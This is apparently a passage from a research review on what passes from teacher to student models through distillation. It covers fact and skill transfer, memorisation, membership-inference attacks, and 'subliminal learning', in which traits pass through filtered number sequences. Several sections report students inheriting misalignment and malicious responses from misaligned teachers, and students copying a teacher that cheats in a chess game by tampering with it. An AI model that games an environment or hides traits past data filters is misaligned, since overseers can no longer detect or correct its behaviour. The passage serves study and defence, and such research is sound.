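Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, studied random facts in models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each fact was a table that assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, and each question required four look-ups in one table. The teacher learned five tables that the student lacked. Unlike Behrens and Zdeborová, Tang and Yang trained the student on prompts about the missing tables, to test whether facts pass from teacher to student when the transfer set requires them.

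With on-policy distillation and reverse KL, students answered 13% of questions about the new tables correctly, against 0.03% for control students. Forward KL passed on much more, raising accuracy from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy was almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the training text. Reverse KL barely penalises a student for giving almost no probability to a correct digit.

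These scores may understate what the students learned, because an answer counted only if all four digits were right. One student wrote 0135 where the table gave 8135. If each digit were right or wrong independently of the others, a score of 11% would mean the student got about 58% of digits right, compared with 10% by guessing.

Students trained with reverse KL still learned skills. When the teacher could combine known facts in a new order, students solved 79% of problems with unfamiliar structures, compared with 0.7% for the controls. A natural-language test showed a similar but weaker contrast between learning facts and learning skills. After distillation from a teacher that knew the answers to 84.55% of 809 questions about 2026, the student scored 9.64%, slightly below its starting score of 11.25%. Distillation from a mathematics teacher raised its student's score from 17.41% to 23.88%.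 A developer who uses reverse KL to keep facts from passing to a student may still pass on the ability to use facts the student already has.

Forward KL doesn't always help with facts either. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) compares it with ordinary next-token training on the same text. A moderate amount of distillation improved factual recall in students that started from random weights, but in a student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, every distillation setting gave lower recall than ordinary training. By that point, the student had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of and only 5% of those it was least certain of. On the remaining facts, the teacher's probabilities were spread out, with little on the correct answer. When a teacher is unsure of a fact, a student may therefore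 learn it less easily from the teacher's probabilities than from the original text.

### Verbatim recall of training text

Most studies of memorisation in language models test whether a model can recite its training text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher on a million web passages. They then trained two smaller models of equal size on the same passages, one (the student) to match the teacher's probabilities and the other in the ordinary way. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given 50 tokens of it, produced exactly the next 50. The table shows how many passages per 10,000 each model memorised.

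| Model family | Distilled student | Ordinary fine-tuning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7 | 17 | 33 |
| Qwen-3 | 26 | 86 | 345 |
| OLMo-2 | 9 | 40 | 890 |

Distillation more than halved memorisation in every model family tested. Borkar and colleagues attribute this to the difference in training targets. Ordinary training pushes a small model towards the exact next word even when the passage is too hard for it, whereas a student trained to match the teacher's probabilities can remain unsure.

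To see what the student had picked up from the teacher, the researchers looked at 1,955 passages that the Pythia teacher had memorised and the ordinary model had not. The student could recite 18 of them. Another student, trained by sequence distillation (which the paper calls hard distillation), recited 50 passages of this kind. To make that student's training text, the researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage and let it continue. Where the teacher had memorised a passage, it wrote out the original, so the student trained on a copy. Both counts are very small compared with a million passages, and prompts that look nothing like the teacher's training text would probably trigger less recitation.

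These low numbers are consistent with the random-label experiments. Behrens and Zdeborová tested whether a student could give the right label for facts withheld from it, while Borkar and colleagues tested whether a student could recite passages it had been given. A student may be unable to recite an article about a chemical but still give the chemical's boiling point. The comparisons also differ, and distillation can leak less than direct training on a text but more than no exposure to it.

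Higher temperatures helped students recover withheld labels, but in Borkar and colleagues' experiments they reduced verbatim recall. The flatter probabilities at higher temperatures probably help a student reconstruct the teacher because they reveal more about unlikely answers, but hinder recitation because they put less weight on the exact next word. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of leakage matters before choosing a temperature to limit it.

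Neither line of work measures how much hazardous knowledge would pass from a production-scale teacher to a student trained on a narrow, unrelated task. Every GPT-2 student received soft labels for at least 20% of the memorised items, while a headline classifier's transfer set might contain no chemistry. Real chemical facts are also connected, so a student that learned some of them might infer others, which is impossible with random labels. The thresholds therefore can't serve as safety limits for a commercial model.

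Memorised test answers are a more realistic case, with mixed findings. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) reported that a very small student scored up to 75% on GPQA when its teacher had trained on the test. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* checked eight classification benchmarks and found that such gains were usually small and statistically insignificant.

### Membership inference

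A student may also retain traces of its teacher's training data that it can't reproduce. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to tell whether a model was trained on it. The usual score, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5. A successful attack shows that the model retains some trace of the record, but not that anyone could extract its contents.

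In *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023), Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tried to infer which records a teacher had trained on from the outputs of students that had never seen the teacher's training data. They trained many teacher-student pairs, including a given record in only some of the teachers' training data, to learn how it changed the student's outputs. Distillation lowered the average risk, but some records remained almost as exposed as in the teacher. In one case, they could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on a photograph of a red parrot, using only a student's predictions on ten other images. Two of these showed birds, and the other eight had similar red colours. Training on the parrot had made the teacher's predictions for those eight slightly more bird-like.

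When a teacher trained on CIFAR-10 labelled images from CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes, its probabilities were more spread out and the attack worked better. A developer who chooses unrelated inputs to protect the teacher's data might therefore expose more of it. Lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 gave mild protection, cutting the share of training records that the attack detected to about a quarter, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

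*Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared six distillation methods for language models, again with separate data for teacher and student. None removed the risk, and attack AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across the methods. Reverse KL leaked least and forward KL most, which fits Tang and Yang's results for facts. Smaller students leaked less but were less capable. But at a false-alarm rate of 5%, attacks on the largest GPT-2 student detected only about 7% of the teacher's training records on average, so an attacker could seldom be sure that a particular record had been used to train the teacher.

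The study also shows why one privacy test can't replace another. Membership was easiest to infer for creative writing and general questions, while verbatim recall was highest for classification and questions answered from a supplied text. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, across 12 pairs of models, teachers protected their training records better than students did.

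How much leakage is detected also depends on the attack. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher sees a confidential reference answer and the student sees only the question. Existing attacks, which mostly measure how probable the student finds the reference answer, reached an average AUC of 0.614 even when the researchers picked the best one for each model. Lu and colleagues instead had the student write new answers and compared its probability for each token with those of eight models trained without the record. Their attack reached 0.875. The best older attack reached 0.826 on the same new answers, so most of the improvement came from examining the student's own writing.

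## How unrelated teacher output can change a student

In the experiments so far, students usually received something connected with what they learned, such as a probability for "3" or soft labels for points near a withheld one. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model trained only on number sequences can come to prefer owls if the model that generated the sequences had the same preference. They called this effect subliminal learning.

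### The owl experiment

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers turn a language model into a teacher by telling it in a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that it loves owls. In some versions they fine-tune the model instead.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers.
3. The researchers discard every completion that breaks a strict number format, so no words remain.
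4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt, and ask it questions such as "What's your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues also trained a control student on numbers written by the same model without the owl prompt. With GPT-4.1, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the journal version.

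The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and students picked up harmful traits as well as harmless preferences. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another student became misaligned after training on maths solutions that the researchers had filtered for correct answers and acceptable content.

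*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a teacher whose answers favored cats. The untrained model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers, the control student in 2.9%, and the student trained on this teacher's output in 91.1%. The teacher chose cats in 90.1%, so the student closed the whole gap between the untrained model and the teacher.

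Most results are weaker. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested several animals on the same Qwen model and measured the probability that an answer begins with the animal's name. That probability rose by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B. Both figures are averaged over the whole of training, which makes them lower than a test of the finished student would give. Still, the preference for some animals didn't transfer at all, and a few animals became less popular.

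### A digit classifier trained on noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small digit classifier, where it is easier to trace. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify MNIST digits using only the first ten. A student with the same random starting weights as the teacher then learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary logits on images of random noise, without receiving any handwritten digits, labels or digit logits.

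Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The students classified 55.28% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues used a similar network to find out which parts of it mattered:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
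|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| No training | 8.37% |
| Same start, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary outputs trained | 8.37% |

Learning digits changes the teacher's hidden layers. These feed all its outputs, so the auxiliary logits change too, even though nobody trained them. To match the new logits, the student has to alter its own hidden layers in a similar way. The student's digit outputs keep their random starting weights, but the altered layers work with them because the teacher's digit outputs started from the same weights. In a student with a different start, the digit outputs would combine the hidden units differently.

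Adding auxiliary outputs helped until there were somewhere between five and ten, and the best students reached about 83%. Noise images worked better than real digits. Li and colleagues argue that noise activates the hidden units in more varied ways, so matching the teacher on noise determines more of its weights. Asano and Saeed's students, by contrast, learned least from noise. The two experiments differ in what the student had to match and in whether it shared the teacher's initial weights.

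### The shared-initialisation theorem

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the first step of a student's training. A simple version needs only a little calculus. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + d$ the teacher's weights, where $d$ is a small change. Choose any inputs at all, and collect a model's outputs on them in one long list, $f(\theta)$. The Jacobian $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For small $d$, the teacher's outputs are therefore

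$$f(\theta_0 + d) \approx f(\theta_0) + Jd$$

The student starts at $\theta_0$ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of that loss is $J^\top\big(f(\theta_0) - f(\theta_0+d)\big)$, or about $-J^\top J d$. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student's weights by

$$\Delta = \eta\, J^\top J d$$

To see whether this step points towards the teacher, take its inner product with $d$:

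$$d^\top \Delta = \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\,\|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the first step never points away from the teacher. If the change $d$ affects the outputs on the chosen inputs, the inner product is positive, and a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's. The inputs can be noise, numbers or headlines. Using KL divergence instead of squared distance adds a weighting between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the result still can't be negative.

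This example uses invented numbers for a model with three weights and one output. Training changes the teacher's weights by $d = (0.2, 0.1, 0)$, and the output's sensitivity to the weights is $J = (1, 0, 2)$, so the teacher's output changes by $Jd = 0.2$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's step is $(0.02, 0, 0.04)$, which reduces the student's distance from the teacher from 0.224 to 0.210. The next table shows what happens to two skills whose scores depend on the weights.

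| Score for the skill | Teacher's gain | Student's change after one step |
|---|---|---|
| $2w_1 + w_2$ | +0.50 | +0.04 |
| $w_1 - w_3$ | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The teacher improved at both skills. The student moved towards the teacher and improved at the first skill, but it got worse at the second because copying the output also raised the third weight. The first score can't fall because $d$ points exactly in the direction that raises it fastest, as it does when a teacher takes a single gradient step on one task. Li and colleagues derive the equivalent result for a digit label. A student can still get worse at the teacher's other skills, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gains any particular one.

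The guarantee also does not cover a student whose starting weights differ from the teacher's. The difference between the two models' outputs then reflects their different starting weights as well as the effect of $d$, so the student's first step could point along $d$ or against it. This does not prove that transfer must fail.

The theorem also covers only one step, which changes the student's weights and therefore its Jacobian. To see what happens later, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would match the auxiliary logits with the direction that would improve digit classification at each step. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction), but they agreed slightly on 78% of steps. When they removed the shared part from every step, digit accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary logits as well as before.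 In this small network, the whole effect came from a very weak tendency repeated over many steps.

### Explanations for language models

The owl teacher doesn't quite fit the theorem, because a system prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The teacher and student are therefore the same network, and $d$ is zero. Researchers have looked for other explanations of how a prompt leaves a trace in numbers and how a student learns from it.

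A model with a preference for owls and a model with a preference for cats would produce the same digits at most positions in a sequence. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer of the preference depends on the rare positions where the digits would differ, called divergence tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the student's loss mostly prevented the transfer. Earlier researchers had suggested that particular numbers are associated with particular animals inside the model, but the preference still transferred when Schrodi and colleagues trained only on numbers without such associations.

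Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, proposed a more general account based on log-linearity. A model's log-probability for a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, under a system prompt $s$, is roughly an inner product of two lists of numbers:

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \psi(s)^\top \phi(p, r)$$

The first list depends only on the system prompt, and the second only on the prompt and response. If a number sequence has a probability of 0.0011 under the owl prompt and 0.0010 under a neutral one, the difference in log-probability is about 0.095. No reader would notice this in one sequence. But across thousands of sequences, such differences all correspond to the same change in $\psi$, and a student can fit them by moving towards the behaviour the owl prompt produces. MIT lecture notes on this account describe the result as amplifying tendencies the model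 already had, not sending it new information.

Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that a teacher can change a student without writing the training text. They scored existing training examples by how well each agreed with a prompted teacher, then trained a student on the highest-scoring ones. The student acquired a trait that nobody had put into the data.

The differences are easier to detect across many sequences. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how much more probable each sequence was under the biased prompt than under neutral ones. This gap correlated weakly with how far a single training step moved the student towards the trait (0.05 to 0.27). When they sorted the sequences into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation rose to between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups would raise almost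 any correlation, but the result fits an effect that builds up slowly.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied this effect using steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They computed a vector for a trait by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under a prompt for the trait. When they added this vector to an unprompted model and trained a student on the numbers that model generated, they reproduced much of the effect. When they removed the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote, almost none of the trait transferred. The student also developed a similar vector during training, and cancelling it removed more than half of the acquired preference.

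This account helps explain why some preferences don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector directly to a Qwen model never produced the preference, and students didn't learn it from numbers either. Adding the student's vector to an untrained Qwen model produced a weaker preference for cats than training did, so the vector is not the full explanation.

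These accounts can all be true at once, and none requires the student to decode a message about owls. Divergence tokens are where the teacher's trait shows in the text, log-linearity describes how many faint traces of it add up, and a steering vector is the form the change takes inside the student.

### How robust the effect is

Most of these experiments train the student with LoRA, which saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and learning a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences when they trained all the weights, or when they replaced Adam, the usual optimiser, with plain gradient descent.

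Later experiments contradict the title of Nief's paper. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a preference passed between copies of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with full training and plain gradient descent. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (Feng, 2026) reports that higher ranks needed more unique sequences, and that repeating the same 10,000 examples was no substitute. A developer therefore can't count on full training to prevent the effect, though it may weaken transfer under ordinary settings.

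More important for testing, Nief and colleagues also found that a student's learned preference can depend on the system prompt. They trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that loved wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in only 13.0% with no system prompt. With Qwen's standard prompt, it named wolves in 0.9% of its answers, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model, so a developer who tested only with that prompt would have concluded that the student disliked wolves.

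The subject of the teacher's prompts also affects how strongly a preference transfers. Li and colleagues had the teacher that preferred cats respond to random numbers, random gibberish or medical questions. Students trained on these responses chose cats 90.8%, 63.1% and 34.3% of the time, respectively, compared with 3.2% for an unbiased model. The narrower subject reduced the transfer, but students trained on the medical responses still chose cats about ten times as often as the unbiased model.

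The student may also end up with a trait that is similar to the teacher's but not the same. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 favourite colours and found strong transfer within clusters of similar colours, so a test for the teacher's exact preference could miss part of the change.

### Teachers and students with different base models

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. Among pairs of different GPT models, transfer worked only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The 2026 journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, slightly widens the condition for transfer to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

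Steering vectors suggest why a trait may not pass through filtered data to a different model. A vector that steers a model toward owls has some effects related to owls and others that arise only from how that model represents things internally. Filtering removes the owl-related effects from the data but leaves the others, which another model can't use. Blank and colleagues found that adding OLMo's vector for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

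Tang and colleagues tested the condition in more detail, using small models whose starting weights, training data order, size and design they could vary. They trained many students on filtered numbers from teachers that had a preference for an animal. The table shows the share of students whose preference exceeded that of every control, and the typical gain among only those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students |
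|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start therefore makes a very large difference, but it isn't strictly necessary. Exceptions are rare but can be large, and one student with a different start and data order gained 61 points. In Pythia, Tang and colleagues often got their strongest cross-model results only after training so long that the students' general language ability suffered.

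Part of the reason may be that their numbers carried a simpler signal than those of larger models. The researchers kept only how often a teacher used each number, then drew new sequences at random from those frequencies. These sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger, instruction-tuned models, by contrast, shuffling the teacher's numbers across its responses had removed most of the effect.

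Preferences passed much more easily between different models when the student received the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation with reverse KL, in which the student wrote continuations of ordinary text that never mentioned the preferred animal. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including some pairs from different families. Tang and Yang had found that reverse KL passes on few new facts, but it can evidently pass on preferences.

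Much of this transfer is ordinary dark knowledge, because the soft labels contain a probability for "bear" at every position. In further tests with forward KL, Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss. Transfer then fell sharply within the same model and almost vanished from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M. Keeping only the teacher's top tokens could increase transfer, which peaked at between 5 and 30 tokens per position. Behrens and Zdeborová had suggested that discarding low probabilities might limit leakage. This may work for memorised facts, but a teacher that prefers bears puts bear-related words among its top ten tokens more than a hundred times as often as normal, so truncation can leave those probabilities in place.

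Text on broad subjects can also pass traits between different models, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives as the main exception to the same-model rule. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), traits passed between models regardless of which one wrote the data and which one trained on it, and they survived 11 kinds of data filtering and rewriting. Answers to open questions have room for word choices and associations that different models interpret in the same way, while a number list has almost none. The same-model rule and this exception are compatible if numbers mostly carry incidental patterns specific to one model, while prose also carries faint meaning that models share.

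When developers prune a student from its teacher, as Mistral does, the two models nearly meet the same-model condition, and the student may already have the trait before distillation begins.

### Remedies

Filtering the content is the obvious precaution, but the number experiments already include it, and students acquired the trait anyway.

Evidence is mixed on whether paraphrasing stops a student from acquiring a teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence from Schrodi and colleagues that paraphrasing destroys the signal. But Yanagisawa and colleagues report that *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) found that traits can survive faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicts the trait. They also paraphrased the prompts in their own maths data, and students still acquired the trait in many cases. The outcome probably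 depends on who does the paraphrasing and how much of the original wording remains.

Starting the student from a different base model works well against number sequences, less well against broad text, and hardly at all against soft labels that include the trait's own words. It also loses an improvement in distillation, which Kitkana and Arora note is why developers often start a student from weights derived from the teacher.

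Other remedies change the training itself. Liminal training, the method Yanagisawa and colleagues propose, adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This is meant to keep the student close to its starting behaviour when it would otherwise pick up the trait, and then let it learn the task. In the tests, five student models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on animal-loving teachers' worked solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

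The table sets those results beside other attempts to change training.

| Remedy | What the student acquired | Without remedy | With remedy | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liminal training | Animal preference from numbers | +3.0 points | +0.2 points | No separate task |
| Liminal training | Animal preference from maths solutions | +3.32 points | +0.85 points | Maths gain fell from 23.0 to 22.2 points |
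| Liminal training | Digit recognition from noise images | 55.28% | 48.97% | Not reported |
| Removing the shared gradient | Digit recognition from noise images | 55.28% | 10.14% | No visible change in imitation |
| Limiting drift in a known direction | Malicious responses from numbers | 29.55% | 6.45% | Small loss of accuracy on number sequences |

Individual results for liminal training differed widely from the averages. Gemma-3-4B's preference rose by 13.32 points without the penalty and still rose by 4.14 points with it. Llama-3-8B gained 34.8 points in maths without the penalty but only 27.5 with it, and this 7.3-point difference is much larger than the average. Freezing the model's early layers was less effective, and freezing more layers reduced maths learning further.

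A constant penalty also works to some extent. As Yanagisawa and colleagues lowered its weight from 10 towards 0.0001, maths performance improved and then levelled off, while the animal preference kept rising. A moderate weight therefore gave most of the maths improvement while still suppressing most of the preference. Applying the penalty only early in training worked better than keeping it constant, and applying it only late worked worse, presumably because the student had already acquired the preference.

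Liminal training failed on noise images. Kitkana and Arora found that the penalty reduced the agreement between imitation and digit learning during the first pass but did not remove it. As the penalty faded, the students resumed learning digits and ended only about 6 points below normal. The method has so far worked better on language models, perhaps because they can learn much of the maths without the trait, whereas the noise student's only task is to match outputs that carry the digit training. Longer training after the penalty fades might also let more of the trait return in language models.

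Their own remedy, removing the shared part of each gradient, worked almost perfectly, but identifying that part requires labelled digits. A developer who wanted to keep a student from learning chemistry this way would need a good set of chemistry questions and would have to compute gradients on them throughout training. The remedy would protect only against the skills those questions covered.

Liu and colleagues' method similarly requires the trait to be known in advance. They use a set of test prompts to measure how far the student has moved in the direction of that trait. If the student moves outside a permitted range, the loss includes the squared distance from the range, which pushes the student back. This cut malicious responses by more than three quarters, but only with a direction the researchers had already worked out from the biased prompt.

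Developers with several datasets for the same task can also combine models when generating answers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes this approach, called consensus decoding, and notes that it stops a trait from being expressed when only a minority of the datasets carry it. Each student has still learned whatever was in its own data, so a student released on its own would not have this protection.

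## Skills and benchmark knowledge passed through unrelated text

A preference for owls is a small change to a model that already knows a lot about animals. When Cloud and colleagues announced subliminal learning online, a reader asked whether it could also teach a student something completely new, such as a few hundred invented digits. The reader guessed that a student would recover only the rough direction of its teacher's training, which could change existing behaviours "but not teach new ones". One of the researchers also doubted that a student could learn a long password this way.

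Two studies from October 2026 tested harder cases than animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to pass on skills, while Mansurov and colleagues tried to pass on knowledge of two science benchmarks.

### A function that no student could know

Dubiński and colleagues wanted a skill that no language model could have picked up from its earlier training, so they generated a small neural network with random weights. The network takes four whole numbers between −50 and 50 and returns four others. It has two hidden layers of 16 units each and 420 parameters. The teacher, a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, needed five passes through 50,000 worked examples to predict the network's outputs well.

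The teacher then wrote text unrelated to the task, consisting of 250,000 continuations of short word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset. The researchers discarded any text that contained a digit or a word from the task's prompt. The student, another copy of the same model, learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The researchers also removed digits, number words and words such as "minus" from these probabilities, so the student received no probability for any number.

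They scored predictions with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is a prediction, $y_i$ the correct answer and $\bar{y}$ the average correct answer. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting the average scores 0.

| Source of the predictions | $R^2$ | Average error |
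|---|---|---|
| Average answer every time | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Linear fit | 0.27 | 4.48 |
| Student trained on sampled text | 0.00 | 5.88 |
| Student trained on probabilities | 0.38 | 3.73 |
| Teacher | 0.92 | 1.05 |

The linear fit multiplies each input by a constant and adds up the results. The researchers calculated its constants from correct answers, so it already contains much information about the network. A student that knew nothing about the network would score about 0. The student trained on probabilities recovered 0.41 of the gap measured from that score, and 0.17 measured from the linear fit. The second figure roughly indicates how much the student learned about the parts of the function that no linear formula can capture.

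The score of 0.38 is also the highest of three. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with two more random networks, and those students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below their linear fits. The three students averaged 0.28, about the same as the linear fits' average. All three beat the linear fit on one of the four outputs, one that linear formulas predict badly. A new skill can therefore pass through unrelated text, though only a crude version did in these experiments.

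The student trained on the same kind of text without the probabilities learned nothing useful about the function. It did learn to answer with four numbers separated by commas, which the original model had done for only 3 of 3,000 questions. Some of this change in format may have come from the comma-separated word lists in the training text. A control student would have shown whether it did, but Dubiński and colleagues compared these students only with the original model and simple formulas.

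### Letter counting

The second task was counting how often a letter occurs in a list of 11 to 13 words, which the student could already do, but poorly. Before any training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got 27.3% of the answers right. The teacher trained on 39,600 labelled examples and reached 97.6%. It then answered Alpaca instructions, and the researchers removed any prompt or answer with words related to counting letters or to spelling. The student trained on the remaining 11,000 examples as ordinary text, without the teacher's probabilities.

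The student's accuracy rose to 44.1%. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same 11,000 prompts got 26.6%. These figures are averages over three training runs on a test of 3,300 questions, so the difference of 17.5 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Dubiński and colleagues then repeated the experiment with LoRA corrections only in the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. The new teacher was slightly less accurate, at 95.2%, but its student reached 59.8%.

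| Layers trained | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Control student, 26.6% | 44.1% | 97.6% | 0.25 |
| Attention only | Original model, 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.48 |

The attention-only experiment had no control student, so the second figure uses the original model's score instead. Using the other experiment's control would also give 0.48. Developers don't usually restrict training this way, as the researchers point out, so the first figure is probably the better guide to ordinary practice.

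The skill did not pass to a different model. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% before training. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the task. Dubiński and colleagues take the failure as further evidence that teacher and student must share a base model. But each answer from 0 to 10 is correct for an equal number of test questions, so giving the same number every time would score 9.1%. Nemotron began at about that level, while Qwen began well above it. The transfer may have failed because the models differed, because Nemotron had no working skill to strengthen, or both.

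### Strengthening a weak skill and conveying a new one

To count letters, a model has to know how words are spelled and keep a running total. The Qwen student could presumably do some of each before training, so it only had to do them more reliably to score better. Training that moves the student roughly toward the teacher can be enough for that, but not for reproducing a random function, whose answers depend on hundreds of specific weights. The theorem about shared initialisation doesn't guarantee a precise copy either.

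The original model gave valid answers in the four-number format when a system prompt described it, so the format is closer to a weak existing skill than a new one. This may be why the student learned the format from sampled text but did not learn the function.

Prompting did not reproduce either skill. Dubiński and colleagues tried six instructions for letter counting, and the best raised the original model's accuracy to only 29.8%. Adding worked examples lowered accuracy. For the random network, a prompt that fully described its architecture left the average error at 12.30. A prompt with 128 worked examples reduced the error to 5.59, which was still worse than giving the average answer every time. A different prompt might work better, but the students evidently learned more than how to follow a simple instruction.

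The researchers also tested steering vectors, which Blank and colleagues had proposed as the main explanation of subliminal learning. They trained a vector directly on the correct answers and added it to the original model at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt. The next table compares the steered model's $R^2$ on the random network with the student's.

| Inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | Student | Teacher |
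|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, as in training | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Numbers ending in .5 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Whole numbers written as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The vector matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on unfamiliar ones, even though it was trained on the answers and the student was not. In letter counting, the best vector scored 48.8%, between the two students' scores. When the correct count was between 11 and 15, higher than any in the teacher's training, the attention-only student was right 11.1% of the time and the vector was never right. One vector at one layer therefore can't account for everything these students learned, though vectors at several layers or positions might explain more of it.

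Tendencies can grow stronger in the same way as weak skills. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences cheated, or tried to, in 58.3% of games. The original model did so in 10.9%, and students of teachers without the tendency did so in at most 7.3%. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students of the cheating teacher cheated or tried to in at least half of their games.

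Skills that a student already has in weak form are the more pressing concern for developers, because most students start as general pre-trained models that know a little about almost every subject. The letter-counting student needed only 11,000 ordinary answers to improve. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with a hazardous skill such as planning a chemical synthesis, which requires many specific facts as well as general competence.

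### Two benchmarks and four channels

Mansurov and colleagues compared more ways of training the student. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B as teachers on questions from GPQA or ARC-Challenge. Each teacher had two students, one that started from the same model as the teacher and one that was smaller. There were two transfer sets of 3,000 examples each, one of number sequences and one of answers to open questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. Students trained either on the teacher's text alone or on the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each position in that text. The two sets and two training methods gave four channels, none of which contained a benchmark question.

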